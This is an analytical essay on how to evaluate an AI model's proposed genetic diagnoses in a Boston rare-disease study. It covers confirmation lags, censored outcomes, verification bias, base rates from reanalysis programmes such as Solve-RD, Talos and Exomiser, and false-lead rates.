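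The very strong item is doubtful for all three variants, because it applies only if losing the gene's product causes the disease. Scientists once thought *HSPB8* frameshifts caused disease this way. However, *Insights on Human Small Heat Shock Proteins and Their Alterations in Diseases* points out that mice without the gene show no muscle disease, and Rashed and colleagues cite later studies in which the altered, longer protein was itself toxic. Without that item, the two de novo variants would reach a probability of only about 0.90. The inherited variant would have only its absence from databases as evidence, and its probability would be 0.32.

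The variants probably cause the disease. The team showed that one of the altered proteins forms clumps in cells, muscle samples had the expected damage, and the affected mother carried her son's variant. A reviewer could count much of this evidence under other criteria. But someone who saw only the class and the three codes would be misled about why the experts were confident.

### When the model and its reviewers read the same papers

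Multiplying odds is correct only if the items of evidence are independent, as Tavtigian and colleagues assume. A variant with one strong and two moderate items gets odds of 350 and a probability of 0.975. If both moderate items come from the same fact, the true odds are 81 and the probability falls to 0.90.

Prediction programs can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI), a series of contests, teams predict the effects of variants before they see the experimental results. Jain, Bakolitsa and colleagues (2024), in *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, re-examined ten contests on changes to single protein building blocks. The selected programs' predictions had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experiments, where 1 would be perfect. The leading programs' correlations with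 each other were 0.6 to 0.9, almost always higher than with the experiments. Shared training data may partly explain this, though in some cases the experiments themselves may have been wrong. Either way, agreement among three programs is much weaker evidence than three independent findings.

Similarly, the Boston model searched the published literature, and the reviewers judged its proposals largely by the same literature and databases. In several of the 18 cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. If an early paper wrongly linked a gene to a disease, it could mislead both the model and the reviewers. The reviewers also saw the model's confidence scores, which may have swayed them.

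This overlap may grow. *Evidence Aggregator* (Twede and Conard, 2025) describes an AI tool that finds papers on a gene and compiles notes on them for analysts, so a reviewer may soon check one model's proposal using another model's summary. *Cassa Lab Publishes New AI Study in Genome Medicine* (BWH Genetics, 2026) presents ClinVar-BERT, a model trained on written variant summaries to pick out variants for review. If laboratories act on its suggestions and submit the results to ClinVar, later models could be trained on classifications that ClinVar-BERT helped produce.

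Some of the confirmation does not depend on the model's argument. The certified laboratory's test is a new measurement of the patient's DNA. For the 22q11.2 deletion, genome sequencing could have shown that the model was wrong. Outside doctors or researchers had already established seven of the diagnoses without seeing the model's argument, though they may have read the same papers. For the other 11, the most useful new evidence would be another patient with the same variant and illness, or an experiment on that variant.

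Checking the papers a model cites is still worthwhile, because a model can cite a paper that doesn't exist or misstate one that does. When the model proposed *S1PR1* as a cause of vitiligo, Brownstein's first reaction was "What? No." But the model had found a paper from about 2000 recommending that researchers seriously consider the gene as a cause, along with others that pieced together how it might work. Brownstein estimated that a person tires after about four pages of search results and that the model had gone to page 30. Brownstein read the papers and found that they supported the model's account. This made the proposal worth testing, but it was not new evidence that *S1PR1* causes vitiligo, because the model had based its proposal on the same papers. The team then contacted the scientist in the next building who had first cloned the gene, and began to investigate further.

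## Proposals that are still open or were never tested

OpenAI has published what became of 18 of the Boston model's proposals and of a few others, such as *S1PR1*. It hasn't said how many of the rest the reviewers ruled out, are still investigating or never followed up. A fair score has to count these groups separately, because an untested proposal, unlike a refuted one, may still be right. It also has to allow for time, since confirming a correct proposal can take years.

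### Waiting for a proposal and waiting for confirmation

Kyra's search for a diagnosis took nearly 20 years, according to OpenAI. Almost all of that time passed before anyone proposed the right gene. The model that named *HSPB8* came out in February 2025 and the study appeared in June 2026, so probably less than a year and a half passed between the proposal and the phone call.

Researchers linked *HSPB8* to muscle disease in 2016, when Kyra was about 18. Before then, a geneticist who attributed her weak muscles to the gene would have been guessing. After 2016 the evidence was in the literature, but nobody connected it with her data for about nine years. An AI system that rereads old files could have shortened only the delay after 2016.

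The *confirmation lag* is the time from when someone proposes an explanation to when it is confirmed or refuted, so Kyra's years without one don't count. A model can propose an explanation in minutes, but the lag depends mostly on laboratory work and on finding relatives or other patients to test. If models propose explanations faster than people can check them, the number of open proposals will grow.

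Some dated cases show how little published evidence can exist for a correct diagnosis when a patient is first tested. In *A three-year follow-up study evaluating clinical utility of exome sequencing*, Fung, Yu and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the exomes of 46 undiagnosed patients in Hong Kong and diagnosed 12. Doctors had requested one patient's first test in March 2016. The first paper linking the responsible gene, *GNB1*, to disease appeared in May, and the laboratory issued its report in June without a diagnosis. Another patient had faults in *COQ7*. When that patient was first tested, only one article had described the condition, in one patient, and the Hong Kong patient later became the third on record. A proposal naming *COQ7* in 2016 would have been correct, but with only one published case, reviewers would have had good reason to leave it open.

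In *Reanalysis of exome negative patients with rare disease*, Schobers, Schieving and colleagues (2022) followed 103 children in the Netherlands whose neurological disorders had no genetic diagnosis in 2015. They eventually found a genetic cause in 31. For 12 of the 31, the laboratory had already reported the right variant as a possible cause. Most of these 12 had to wait for someone to publish the link between the gene and the disease, which took 3.3 years on average. After publication, the diagnosis took another 1.2 years. Automated reanalysis could remove much of this last delay, but it can't speed up publication.

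### How long uncertain findings stay uncertain

A variant of uncertain significance is in effect a proposal that a laboratory has written down and dated, so records of these variants are the largest source of data on how long proposals take to be confirmed. Many of these variants are weaker than deliberate proposals, since a laboratory may list a variant only because it turned up in a gene on the test.

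*Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* counts how often laboratories updated their own entries in ClinVar. *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance* (Chen, Facio and colleagues, 2023) reviews eight years of records from Invitae, a large American testing company. Two smaller studies followed people tested for inherited cancer risk. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* covers two sites in southern California, and *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry* (Pleasant, Boggan and colleagues, 2025) covers two centres in Michigan. *Clinical utility of periodic reinterpretation of CNVs of uncertain significance* describes a hospital in Nancy, France, that re-examined every uncertain copy-number variant it had reported.

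| Records | Findings followed | Reclassified | Downgrades among the reclassified | Time to reclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar, 2016–2019 | 272,581 | 0.95% | 75% | not given |
| Invitae, 2014–2022 | 512,983 | 7.3% | 80% | mean 22 months (upgrades), 31 months (downgrades) |
| California, 1996–2017 | 1,816 | 17% | 90% | median 3.55 years |
| Michigan, 2013–2023 | 1,032 | 20% | 92% | mean 2.8 years |
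| Nancy, 8 years | 372 | 33% | 90% | not given |

The share of variant classifications that changed ranges from under 1% to a third. The studies covered different kinds of variant, but much of the difference probably comes from how thoroughly people rechecked the classifications. The ClinVar figure counts only entries that a laboratory revisited and changed within three and a half years, whereas the hospital in Nancy reviewed everything.

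In all five sets of records, at least three-quarters of the reclassified findings moved towards harmless. At Invitae, changes towards harmful came sooner than changes towards harmless, which suggests that an uncertain variant becomes less likely to prove harmful the longer it stays unresolved. But laboratories may have looked first at the variants they suspected most, which would produce the same pattern.

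In the Invitae records, evidence that a variant was *de novo* was more than 1,000 times as common among upgraded variants as among those that stayed uncertain. Getting that evidence requires testing both parents, which is far easier than doing a laboratory experiment.

### Finding a second patient

When a proposal names a gene not yet linked to any disease, testing the parents is rarely enough to confirm it. Reviewers usually want an unrelated patient with a damaged copy of the same gene and similar symptoms. *International Cooperation to Enable the Diagnosis of All Rare Genetic Diseases* (Boycott, Rath and colleagues, 2017) points out that only a few people in the world may have the same undiagnosed condition.

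Researchers look for these patients through Matchmaker Exchange, a network of databases that alerts people who have submitted the same candidate gene. One of its databases, GeneMatcher, had received 12,414 genes by June 2020. *PhenoDB, GeneMatcher and VariantMatcher, tools for analysis and sharing of sequence data* (Wohler, Martin and colleagues, 2021) found that 38% of the genes had never had a match, and more than half of those had been in the database for over a year. Researchers had published 302 genes with the help of a match, 73% of them after more than a year in the database.

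A match means only that two people are interested in the same gene. Wohler and colleagues describe a research centre that submitted 768 genes, of which 651 had a match. The centre followed up 413 of the 768 and found 33 for which the patients had similar symptoms. Researchers have published 30 of the 33. The success rate is 91% if measured against the 33 convincing matches, 7% against the genes followed up and 4% against all the genes submitted. In three of the failed matches, both submissions described the same patient.

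Published success rates for matching are easy to misread because some are per match and others are per gene. *Leaving no patient behind!* reports that about half of submitted genes get a match and about 15% of matches succeed. *Outcome of over 1500 matches through the Matchmaker Exchange* describes two years of submissions by the Canadian programme Care4Rare, in which 15% of 194 candidate genes led to a collaboration. That is about 29 genes from 1,514 matches, so if each gene needed only one good match, about one match in 50 succeeded. A collaboration also does not yet confirm that the gene causes disease.

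Seaby, Smedley and colleagues (2022) came closer to tracking a fixed set of proposals over time in *A gene-to-patient approach uplifts novel disease gene discovery*. In 2019 they searched data from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme, for new mutations that should disable an important gene. They listed 126 genes that the OMIM catalogue did not yet link to a disease. By 2021, other groups had published 23 of these (18%) as disease genes.

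Of the 18 strongest candidates, those with at least two unrelated patients who shared a symptom, 11 (61%) were confirmed. But five of the 11 were already in the literature when the team made its list and had not yet been added to OMIM. Of the 13 that were still open in 2019, other groups confirmed six (46%) within two years.

### Why 10 out of 100 and 10 out of 30 both mislead

Suppose a model makes 100 proposals and a team follows each for a year. Laboratories confirm 10 and refute 20, and 70 are still open. Those 70 have *censored outcomes*, meaning the team stopped observing before learning whether they were correct.

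The share of proposals confirmed within a year is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Using that figure to estimate how many proposals are right means counting every open proposal as wrong. Dividing by only the 30 resolved proposals gives 33%, but using that figure means assuming that the open proposals will turn out to be right as often as the resolved ones.

There is little reason to expect that, because some answers come faster than others. Researchers can refute a proposal in minutes if a population database shows that the variant is common, while confirming a new disease gene can take years. In that case, the open proposals may be better than the resolved ones. If half of the 70 eventually prove right, the total share correct is 45%. But confirmation can also be quick, for instance when ClinVar already lists the variant as pathogenic, in which case the remaining proposals may be mostly bad. If only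 two of the 70 prove right, the total is 12%. The one-year count shows only that the total lies between 10% and 80%.

*Is There Potential Clinical Utility in Reporting Variants of Uncertain Significance*, a study of prenatal testing, covers 41 fetuses for which doctors had reported an uncertain variant. Laboratories later upgraded 23 of these variants to likely pathogenic, which is 56% of all 41, or 79% of the 29 with full follow-up. Nine of the other 12 pregnancies had ended without a post-mortem examination. Those pregnancies may have involved the most severe illnesses, so there is no good reason to assume that the missing cases resemble the others. If laboratories had upgraded all 12 as well, the share would be 85% of all 41.

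Censoring also distorts average lags. The Michigan mean of 2.8 years comes from the 20% of variants that laboratories had reclassified by December 2023. A variant first reported in December 2021 could add a lag of at most two years to that average. The mean will probably rise as slower reclassifications are added. Pleasant and colleagues also found that the odds of reclassification fell by 19% with each later year of testing, as would be expected if newer variants had simply had less time to be reclassified.

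One simple remedy is to give every proposal the same amount of time. *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* counts only changes within two years of the first test, among patients followed for at least that long. The rates are comparable from year to year, but they leave out later changes.

### Confirmation and refutation as competing outcomes

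*Cumulative incidence* makes use of the longer records as well. It is the estimated share of proposals that have reached a particular outcome by a particular time. Confirmation and refutation are *competing outcomes*, because a proposal that reaches one can no longer reach the other. For each period, the calculation is:

newly confirmed share = share still open × (number confirmed ÷ number still under observation)

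The same formula gives the newly refuted share. In the example, suppose 30 of the 70 open proposals are only a year old, so the team can observe a second year for only the other 40. During that year, laboratories confirm four of the 40 and refute eight.

| | Confirmed | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Change in the second year | 70% × 4/40 = 7% | 70% × 8/40 = 14% | −21% |
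| After two years | 17% | 34% | 49% |

A simple count would give 14 confirmed proposals out of 100. This understates the two-year confirmation rate because 30 of the proposals have not yet had two years to be confirmed.

A common mistake is to treat refuted proposals as censored when calculating the confirmed share, as if laboratories might still confirm them. Doing this, and likewise treating confirmed proposals as censored when calculating the refuted share, gives 19% confirmed and 36% refuted. With the 49% still open, the total is 104%.

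The method assumes that the 30 newer proposals will do in their second year as the 40 older ones did. This would be false if a better model made the newer ones, or if the team stopped tracking proposals it thought were hopeless. The team must also have recorded every proposal on the day it was made, because a list put together afterwards will tend to include the successes people remember.

The assumption that outcomes are final also often fails in genetics. Laboratories in the California study reclassified 315 variants, 51 of them more than once. Fung and colleagues describe a patient with an *MFN2* variant that analysts found in 2016 but set aside because the patient had no sign of the nerve disease it causes. On reanalysis they called the variant likely pathogenic, although the patient, by then 14, still did not have the typical disease. A team could handle such reversals by recording the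 first and latest decisions separately.

It also matters whether a proposal claims that a gene explains a particular patient's illness or that it can cause disease at all. By 2021, laboratories had found a different genetic cause in 15 of the patients whose data had led Seaby and colleagues to a candidate gene. This is evidence that the candidate does not explain those patients' illnesses, but the gene might still cause disease in someone else. The 15 patients therefore can't go into the same calculation as the 23 published genes. Refutations are also harder to date than confirmations, since researchers seldom publish a paper reporting that a gene does not cause a disease.

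### When reviewers test only the promising proposals

Even a perfect cumulative incidence curve shows only how many proposals people have confirmed, which depends on which ones they chose to test. In the Boston study, according to OpenAI, the model's confidence scores helped guide reviewers to the most promising candidates. Using the scores this way is sensible for finding diagnoses, but makes it hard to learn how often the model is right when its confidence is low.

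Suppose a model makes 200 proposals and gives 50 of them high confidence. Laboratories test all 50, but only 10 of the other 150.

| Confidence | Proposals | Tested | Found right | Estimated right in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Lower | 150 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 32 | 60 |

*Precision* is the share of proposals that are right. Among the tested proposals it is 32 out of 60, or 53%. This overestimates precision for the full set because 50 of the 60 tested proposals were high-confidence, compared with 50 of all 200. This error is called *verification bias*, and a scorer can correct it by weighting each group by its full size. Two of the ten tested lower-confidence proposals were right, so about 30 of all 150 should be. Adding the 30 correct high-confidence proposals gives a precision of about 60 out of 200, or 30%.

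The same bias makes the confidence score look better than it is. According to the corrected figures, a hospital that ignored every proposal without high confidence would miss half of the correct ones. The uncorrected figure is only 6%, because 30 of the 32 correct proposals that laboratories know of had high confidence.

The correction holds only if someone picked the ten at random. If reviewers chose the ten that looked best, the remaining 140 are probably worse. In the extreme case, none of the 140 is right and precision is 16%. Even a random sample of ten is very small. Two successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56%, so overall precision could be between 17 and 57%. If laboratories tested 40 at random and found eight right, the range for overall precision would narrow to roughly 22 to 42%. The Boston team could run this check on its own low-confidence proposals,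 though it would use specialists' time on many that will fail.

Schobers and colleagues studied 103 undiagnosed Dutch children. Over five years, 45 of them returned to the clinic for more tests, and 17 of those (38%) received a genetic diagnosis. The team then reanalysed the cases of all the children who still had no diagnosis, including the 58 who had not returned. It found a genetic cause in 11 of those 58 (19%) and in three more of the children who had returned, bringing the total to 31 diagnoses. Applying the 38% rate to all 103 children would have predicted 39, and counting only the diagnoses from return visits would have given 17.

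Four American laboratories grade their variants of uncertain significance (VUS) as high, middle or low by how likely they are to cause disease. In *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2024) found that 10.2% of the high-graded variants later changed class or grade, and that no low-graded variant was reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The grades therefore seem informative.

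Of the 151,368 variants in the study, which included some that were never uncertain, 96.7% kept the same classification. The two laboratories with complete histories had evaluated most of their variants only once, so an unchanged classification clearly often means that nobody re-evaluated the variant. Among variants that they evaluated at least twice, 12% changed at one laboratory and 25% at the other. These rates may be too high for variants in general, because a laboratory is more likely to re-evaluate a variant when new evidence has come in.

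Funding rules can keep proposals open too. Australia's public insurance pays for two rounds of reanalysis to look for new candidate variants in some children, if a doctor requests it. Best and colleagues note that the funding does not cover reassessing variants that a laboratory has already reported as uncertain.

### The *S1PR1* proposal

The Boston model's proposal about vitiligo is still open. The patient, who was in the neurodevelopmental group, has a deletion that removes 11 amino acids from the receptor that *S1PR1* encodes. The proposal is that the altered receptor could reduce pigment production and help immune cells persist in the skin. This fits what researchers know about vitiligo, which Ezzedine and colleagues (2025) describe as an autoimmune disease. Even if this is correct, the deletion may be unrelated to the patient's neurodevelopmental condition, so the case could remain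 unsolved.

Two facts support starting with a low probability. According to the Disorder Mechanisms Knowledge Base's *Vitiligo* page, the condition does not follow single-gene inheritance, and about 50 places in the genome affect its risk. Vitiligo is also common, affecting very roughly one person in 100 to 200, so a few of the study's 376 patients could have it by coincidence. Each of those patients would have many rare variants that a model could use to construct an explanation.

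According to Matchmaker Exchange, one more patient with a damaging variant in the same gene and overlapping symptoms may be enough to identify the cause of most rare diseases. That standard is too weak here because vitiligo is common. If researchers found 20 unrelated people with damaging *S1PR1* variants, the chance that at least one had vitiligo by coincidence would be 10 to 18%. Several people with both a damaging variant and vitiligo would be much more convincing, especially if they had the same deletion or if the deletion and vitiligo occurred together in a large family.

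To test the mechanism more directly, researchers could put the deletion into pigment cells and see whether the cells make less pigment, then correct it and see whether the pigment returns. They could also test whether immune cells with the deletion stay in the skin longer than normal ones. Positive results from both experiments, together with several more patients, would make a strong case.

Finding that the deletion is fairly common in people without vitiligo, or that the shortened receptor works normally in both pigment cells and immune cells, would count heavily against the proposal. A healthy parent with the same deletion would be weaker evidence against it, since many people who carry a risk variant never become ill. If the shortened receptor changed pigment production but had no effect on immune cells, the proposal would be right about the gene and its effect on pigment but wrong about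 its effect on immune cells.

The result may also fall between confirmation and refutation. The deletion could raise the risk of vitiligo without being enough to cause it, which would be a discovery but not the single-gene explanation the team asked for. Bennett and colleagues mention two low-graded variants that laboratories eventually reclassified as risk variants. A team that scores proposals should decide before the results arrive whether such an outcome counts as a success.

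Spichak reported in late August 2026 that researchers were investigating whether the variant causes vitiligo. Brownstein hopes it could lead to a new treatment. The proposal is still open and could remain so for a long time. If no second patient turns up in the next few years, that will be only weak evidence against it, because doctors rarely sequence the DNA of people whose only complaint is vitiligo. *Considerations for reporting variants in novel candidate genes* recommends that laboratories submit candidate genes to Matchmaker Exchange, which would alert the Boston team whenever someone else submitted *S1PR1*.

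## How many unsolved cases could be solved by anyone

To judge whether 18 diagnoses from 376 cases is a good result, we need a *base rate*, the share of unsolved cases that any competent reanalysis would solve at a given date. If a specialist with up-to-date databases would have solved 20 of these cases, the Boston model did no better than standard practice, but it did much better if the specialist would have solved five.

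A "competent" reanalysis here uses current public databases and standard software for the main kinds of variant, and has trained reviewers judge the results under the ACMG/AMP rules. The base rate would be lower for a quick automated search and higher for a year of work by the world's best geneticists.

### Solvable today and solvable in principle

The base rate is lower than the share of unsolved patients who have a findable genetic cause. Nobody knows that share, because a negative report does not show why the search failed.

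Solve-RD pooled data on unsolved families from 12 European countries and Canada. *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* (Wüstner, Ellwanger and colleagues, 2026) describes 75 of these families who still had no diagnosis after extensive testing. The project sequenced their DNA again with long-read technology, which reads much longer pieces at a time, and confirmed a diagnosis in 11 families (14.7%). The new data revealed rearrangements, repeat expansions and changes deep inside genes that earlier analyses had missed, and that rereading the old files might never have exposed.

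In other families, the stored data already contained the cause. *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* (Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with signs of an inherited disorder that causes bowel polyps and cancer. The family history already pointed to the gene *APC*. Routine testing had missed a deletion of about 200 DNA letters because the laboratory's probes did not cover that spot. A broader search for missing stretches of DNA found it. Anyone who had run such a search on this patient's data could have made the diagnosis.

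The base rate also changes over time. By early 2023, Solve-RD had solved 441 of its 3,788 families with neurological or neuromuscular diseases, or 11.6%. Three years later the total was 575, or 15.2%. Of the 134 newly solved families, 21 were explained by a repeat expansion in the gene *FGF14*, which researchers had only recently recognised as a cause of late-onset ataxia, a loss of coordination. Before that discovery, even an excellent reanalysis would have left those 21 families unsolved. Some of the 134 diagnoses relied on new laboratory data, so better knowledge does not explain the whole increase.

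### What other programmes have found

The usual benchmark for the share of unsolved cases that reanalysis solves is 10%, a pooled estimate that Best and colleagues cite. The estimate comes from 29 studies, with a median of about 24 months before reanalysis, and its 95% confidence interval is 6 to 13%. That interval describes uncertainty about the average. Results from single studies vary far more, from 2 to 31% according to Rockowitz and colleagues, so a hospital starting its own programme could easily get a result outside 6 to 13%.

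The main Solve-RD reanalysis covered 6,004 families. Laurie and colleagues report that a systematic search diagnosed 506 of them (8.4%). Local experts working in parallel diagnosed another 249, bringing the total to 12.6%. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* (Matalonga, Hernández-Ferrer and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier, much narrower search that looked only for rare variants already known to be pathogenic. That search solved 120 of 4,411 cases (2.7%), with others still under investigation.

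Talos is an open-source program that Australian and American researchers built to reanalyze genomic data automatically as databases grow. *Automated reanalysis of genomic data for rare disease diagnostics at scale* (2026) reports 241 diagnoses among 4,735 undiagnosed people, a yield of 5.1%. Microsoft, one of the partners, says in *Talos* that accredited laboratories confirmed all the variants as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Exomiser, an older program that ranks variants partly by how well they match a patient's symptoms, had a lower yield of 1.9% in the 100,000 Genomes Project. *Efficient reinterpretation of rare disease cases using Exomiser* (2024) reports 463 diagnoses among 24,015 unsolved patients.

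Boston Children's own programme, separate from the OpenAI study, used a neural network trained on variants that laboratories had reported. It screened 2,144 patients and flagged 42. For 33 of those 42, doctors considered the variants highly likely to be the cause.

| Programme | Unsolved cases | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled analysis of 29 studies | about 9,500 people | 10% | new diagnoses |
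| Solve-RD, systematic search | 6,004 families | 8.4% | new diagnoses |
| Solve-RD, with local experts | 6,004 families | 12.6% | new diagnoses |
| Solve-RD, known variants only | 4,411 cases | 2.7% | cases solved so far |
| Talos | 4,735 people | 5.1% | laboratory-confirmed diagnoses |
| Exomiser, 100,000 Genomes Project | 24,015 people | 2% | new diagnoses |
| Boston Children's programme | 2,144 people | 1.5% | strong suspicions, before laboratory confirmation |
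| OpenAI study | 376 people | 4.8% | laboratory-confirmed diagnoses |

### Why the percentages do not rank the methods

The programmes searched for different things in different patients, so the table does not show that the OpenAI model is three times as good as the Boston programme's neural network, or half as good as the average study.

The two Solve-RD searches show how much scope matters. The narrow search could find only variants that a database already listed as harmful. The later one also covered new disease genes, missing or duplicated stretches of DNA, repeat expansions and mitochondrial DNA. Of the 461 small variants it identified as causes, 207 were not in ClinVar, so the project's experts had to classify them.

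Yields also depend on how good the previous review was. New links between genes and diseases, often given as the reason for late diagnoses, accounted for only 32% of the Talos diagnoses and 67 of Solve-RD's 461 small variants. Better filtering and analysis accounted for 45% of the Talos diagnoses. In Solve-RD, 70 of the causal variants were already listed as pathogenic in ClinVar, but earlier reviewers had thought they didn't fit the patient's illness well enough. A hospital whose specialists reviewed cases carefully the first time will have fewer such cases left, so a new tool will seem less effective there. In discussing its own study, OpenAI says that higher yields usually come from studies that include new cases or well-known disorders awaiting genetic confirmation.

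The number of cases that can be solved also depends on how long ago the files were last searched. The Talos team ran the program every month for 29 months, and 92% of the diagnoses came from the first pass over each group of patients. Later passes produced about one new variant to check per 200 cases. The same program would therefore have a good yield on files that nobody had opened for five years and almost none on files it had analyzed a month earlier. For one patient, researchers published the key discovery a month after the test, but nobody connected the two until Talos reanalyzed the data years later.

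The rate of new findings also depends on which patients doctors choose for reanalysis. At Boston Children's, reanalysis at a doctor's request changed 17% of the reports, while the hospital-wide programme flagged only 2% of patients. Doctors presumably asked about the patients they thought most likely to benefit, and some of the changes removed a finding. *Re-evaluation and re-analysis of 152 research exomes* (Bartolomaeus, Hentschel and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar figure of 18%, but this is the share of families with any clinically relevant change. Those changes included downgrading ten variants previously classed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so treating the 18% as a diagnostic yield would count lost diagnoses as new ones.

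Many of the published studies are also small. *Approach to Cohort-Wide Re-Analysis of Exome Data in 1000 Individuals* notes that researchers typically reanalyse about 50 to 100 people by hand. Five diagnoses in 50 people is a yield of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 22%. James, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients*, solved two of 48 cases. The 95% confidence interval for their yield, 0.5 to 14.3%, includes almost every figure in the table. Most of their patients were infants when first tested, and many genetic syndromes are hard to recognise at that age.

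### Estimating the cases that every search missed

A method's yield is a minimum for the base rate of solvable cases, because every method misses some. When two methods search the same cases, the overlap in what they solve gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next.

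In Solve-RD, Laurie and colleagues were able to check 147 of the local experts' diagnoses against the systematic search, which would also have found 114 of them, or 78%. If that rate holds for all 249 of the experts' diagnoses, the systematic search alone would have solved about 699 families. If those 699 are 78% of all the solvable families, then about 900 of the 6,004 families, or 15%, were solvable.

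This estimate assumes that the cases the experts solved were no easier for the software than other solvable cases. That is doubtful, because a well-described patient with a typical disease is easier for both to diagnose. The true share was therefore probably above 15%, unless the project credited many shared discoveries to the systematic search, which would make the estimate too high. The 15% figure applies to Solve-RD's patients in the early 2020s and can't be assumed to hold for Boston.

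### How the mix of patients produced 4.8%

The 376 cases came from four groups with very different yields. The intervals below are exact 95% binomial intervals calculated from OpenAI's counts.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9–17.6% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8–15.9% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7–40.5% |
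| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1–3.6% |

Early psychosis has the highest yield but also the widest interval. One fewer diagnosis would have halved its yield to 6.7%, so there is no good evidence that the model does better on psychosis than on neurodevelopmental conditions. The low yield for sudden deaths is much more certain.

The overall yield is an average of the four groups' yields, weighted by number of cases. Sudden deaths make up 53% of the cases and pull the average down. Without them, the model's proposals led to 16 diagnoses in 176 cases, or 9.1%. If the study had instead included 200 neurodevelopmental cases and 100 sudden deaths, with the same yield in each group, there would have been 27 diagnoses and an overall yield of 7.2%, even though the model was no better.

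OpenAI says the yields partly reflect how likely each group was to have a single-gene explanation. *The 100,000 Genomes Pilot on Rare Disease Diagnosis in Healthcare* shows the same effect in first-time testing, with a yield of 35% among patients whose illness probably had a single-gene cause and 11% among those whose illness probably had more complex causes. A sudden death in childhood can have many non-genetic causes, so most of those 200 cases may have had no genetic explanation.

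A fairer comparison matches the groups by disease. Solve-RD's systematic search diagnosed 158 of 1,857 families (8.5%) in a group that combined neurodevelopmental disorders and malformations, and 96 of 1,517 (6.3%) in its neuromuscular group. At those rates, the Boston study's 100 neurodevelopmental and 61 neuromuscular cases would have produced about 12 diagnoses, and they actually produced 14. If we include the diagnoses by Solve-RD's local experts, the rates rise to 16.3% and 9.1%, and the expected number rises to about 22.

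The model's results in these two groups look like those of a good conventional reanalysis, though the comparison is rough. Most Boston packets included both parents' data, compared with 22% of Solve-RD families, which should have made the Boston cases easier. The model also had at least two more years of published discoveries to draw on. But many of the Boston cases had already been through several commercial or hospital analyses, which should have made them harder. With only 14 diagnoses, chance could hide a large difference in either direction.

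### How many leads end in a diagnosis

The base rate also limits how often a proposal can be right. If the Boston model had named exactly one candidate per case, 18 of its 376 proposals would have led to a diagnosis, or about one in 21. Its reports usually named several candidates, so the real proportion was lower.

A simple model shows what determines this proportion. Let *s* be the share of cases that are solvable and *q* the chance that the system names the right cause in a solvable case. Let *f* be the false-lead rate, the chance that the system names a wrong candidate when it has not found the right one. If it names at most one candidate per case, then:

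share of proposals that are right = *sq* / (*sq* + (1 − *sq*) × *f*)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are solvable and a system finds the cause in 80 of them. In each of the other 920 cases, it either names a wrong candidate or reports no finding. If it names a wrong candidate in half of those 920, it makes 460 false proposals and 80 correct ones, so about 15% of its proposals are right.

The table repeats this calculation for other values, keeping *q* at 80%. This is close to the Boston model's result on solved neuromuscular cases, where it gave the correct diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 cases (79%).

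| Solvable share | Always names a candidate (*f* = 100%) | *f* = 50% | *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% right | 8% right | 29% right |
| 10% | 8% right | 15% right | 47% right |
| 15% | 12% right | 21% right | 58% right |

If a system names one candidate for every case, the share of its proposals that are correct can't exceed the share of cases that are solvable. When 10% of cases are solvable, at least 90% of its proposals must be wrong. The better way to reduce false leads is to let the system report that it has found nothing. In the table, cutting the false-lead rate from 100% to 10% helps much more than tripling the number of solvable cases.

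The program Talos follows this approach and is deliberately conservative. In one test, on critically ill infants and children whose data experts had already analysed by hand, it recovered 90% of the known diagnoses within its scope. It returned about 1.3 candidates per family when the parents' data were also available. At that rate it would have produced around 6,200 candidates for the 4,735 undiagnosed people, or one diagnosis for every 26 candidates. The true proportion was probably lower, because most of those people had no parental data and the program would have had more candidates to choose from. One in 21 is not a bad rate for this kind of work, even if the model's real rate was some way below it.

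False leads are less of a burden when reviewers can dismiss them quickly. Solve-RD's experts reviewed more than 50,000 variants to find the 461 small ones that caused disease, fewer than one in 100. But they spent only 4.8 minutes on each variant, or about 43 minutes per patient. Over 6,004 families, that is roughly 4,300 hours, or eight and a half hours per diagnosis from the systematic search. If the Boston model made between 750 and 2,250 proposals and reviewers could dismiss them as quickly, the work would take 60 to 180 hours, or three to ten hours per diagnosis. It could take much longer, because a written argument with citations probably takes more time to check than a row in a table.

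The reviewer's experience also matters. James and colleagues gave the same 48 short lists of variants to an experienced analyst and a novice. The novice found both confirmed diagnoses and three of the four other possibilities that the experienced analyst had noted, but also made ten false-positive diagnoses. Even when software shortens the list, a reviewer still needs to be able to tell which candidates are wrong.

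A yield alone can't measure a system's skill. When every proposal is checked, the formula gives a yield of *s* × *q*, and many combinations of the two produce the same result. A yield of 4.8% could mean that 6% of the cases were solvable and the model found the cause in 80% of them, that 12% were solvable and it found 40%, or that 15% were solvable and it found 32%. The first system would be excellent, while the last would miss about two-thirds of the patients it could have helped. The model's performance on solved cases favours the first reading, but solved cases are probably easier than unsolved ones that are still solvable.

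### The same cases on the same date

To separate the model's skill from the difficulty of the cases, researchers would need to give the same 376 cases to a standard program or a new team of experts, with the knowledge available when the model was tested. The Boston study did not include this comparison. The specialists who had failed to solve the cases are not a fair substitute, because many examined them years earlier.

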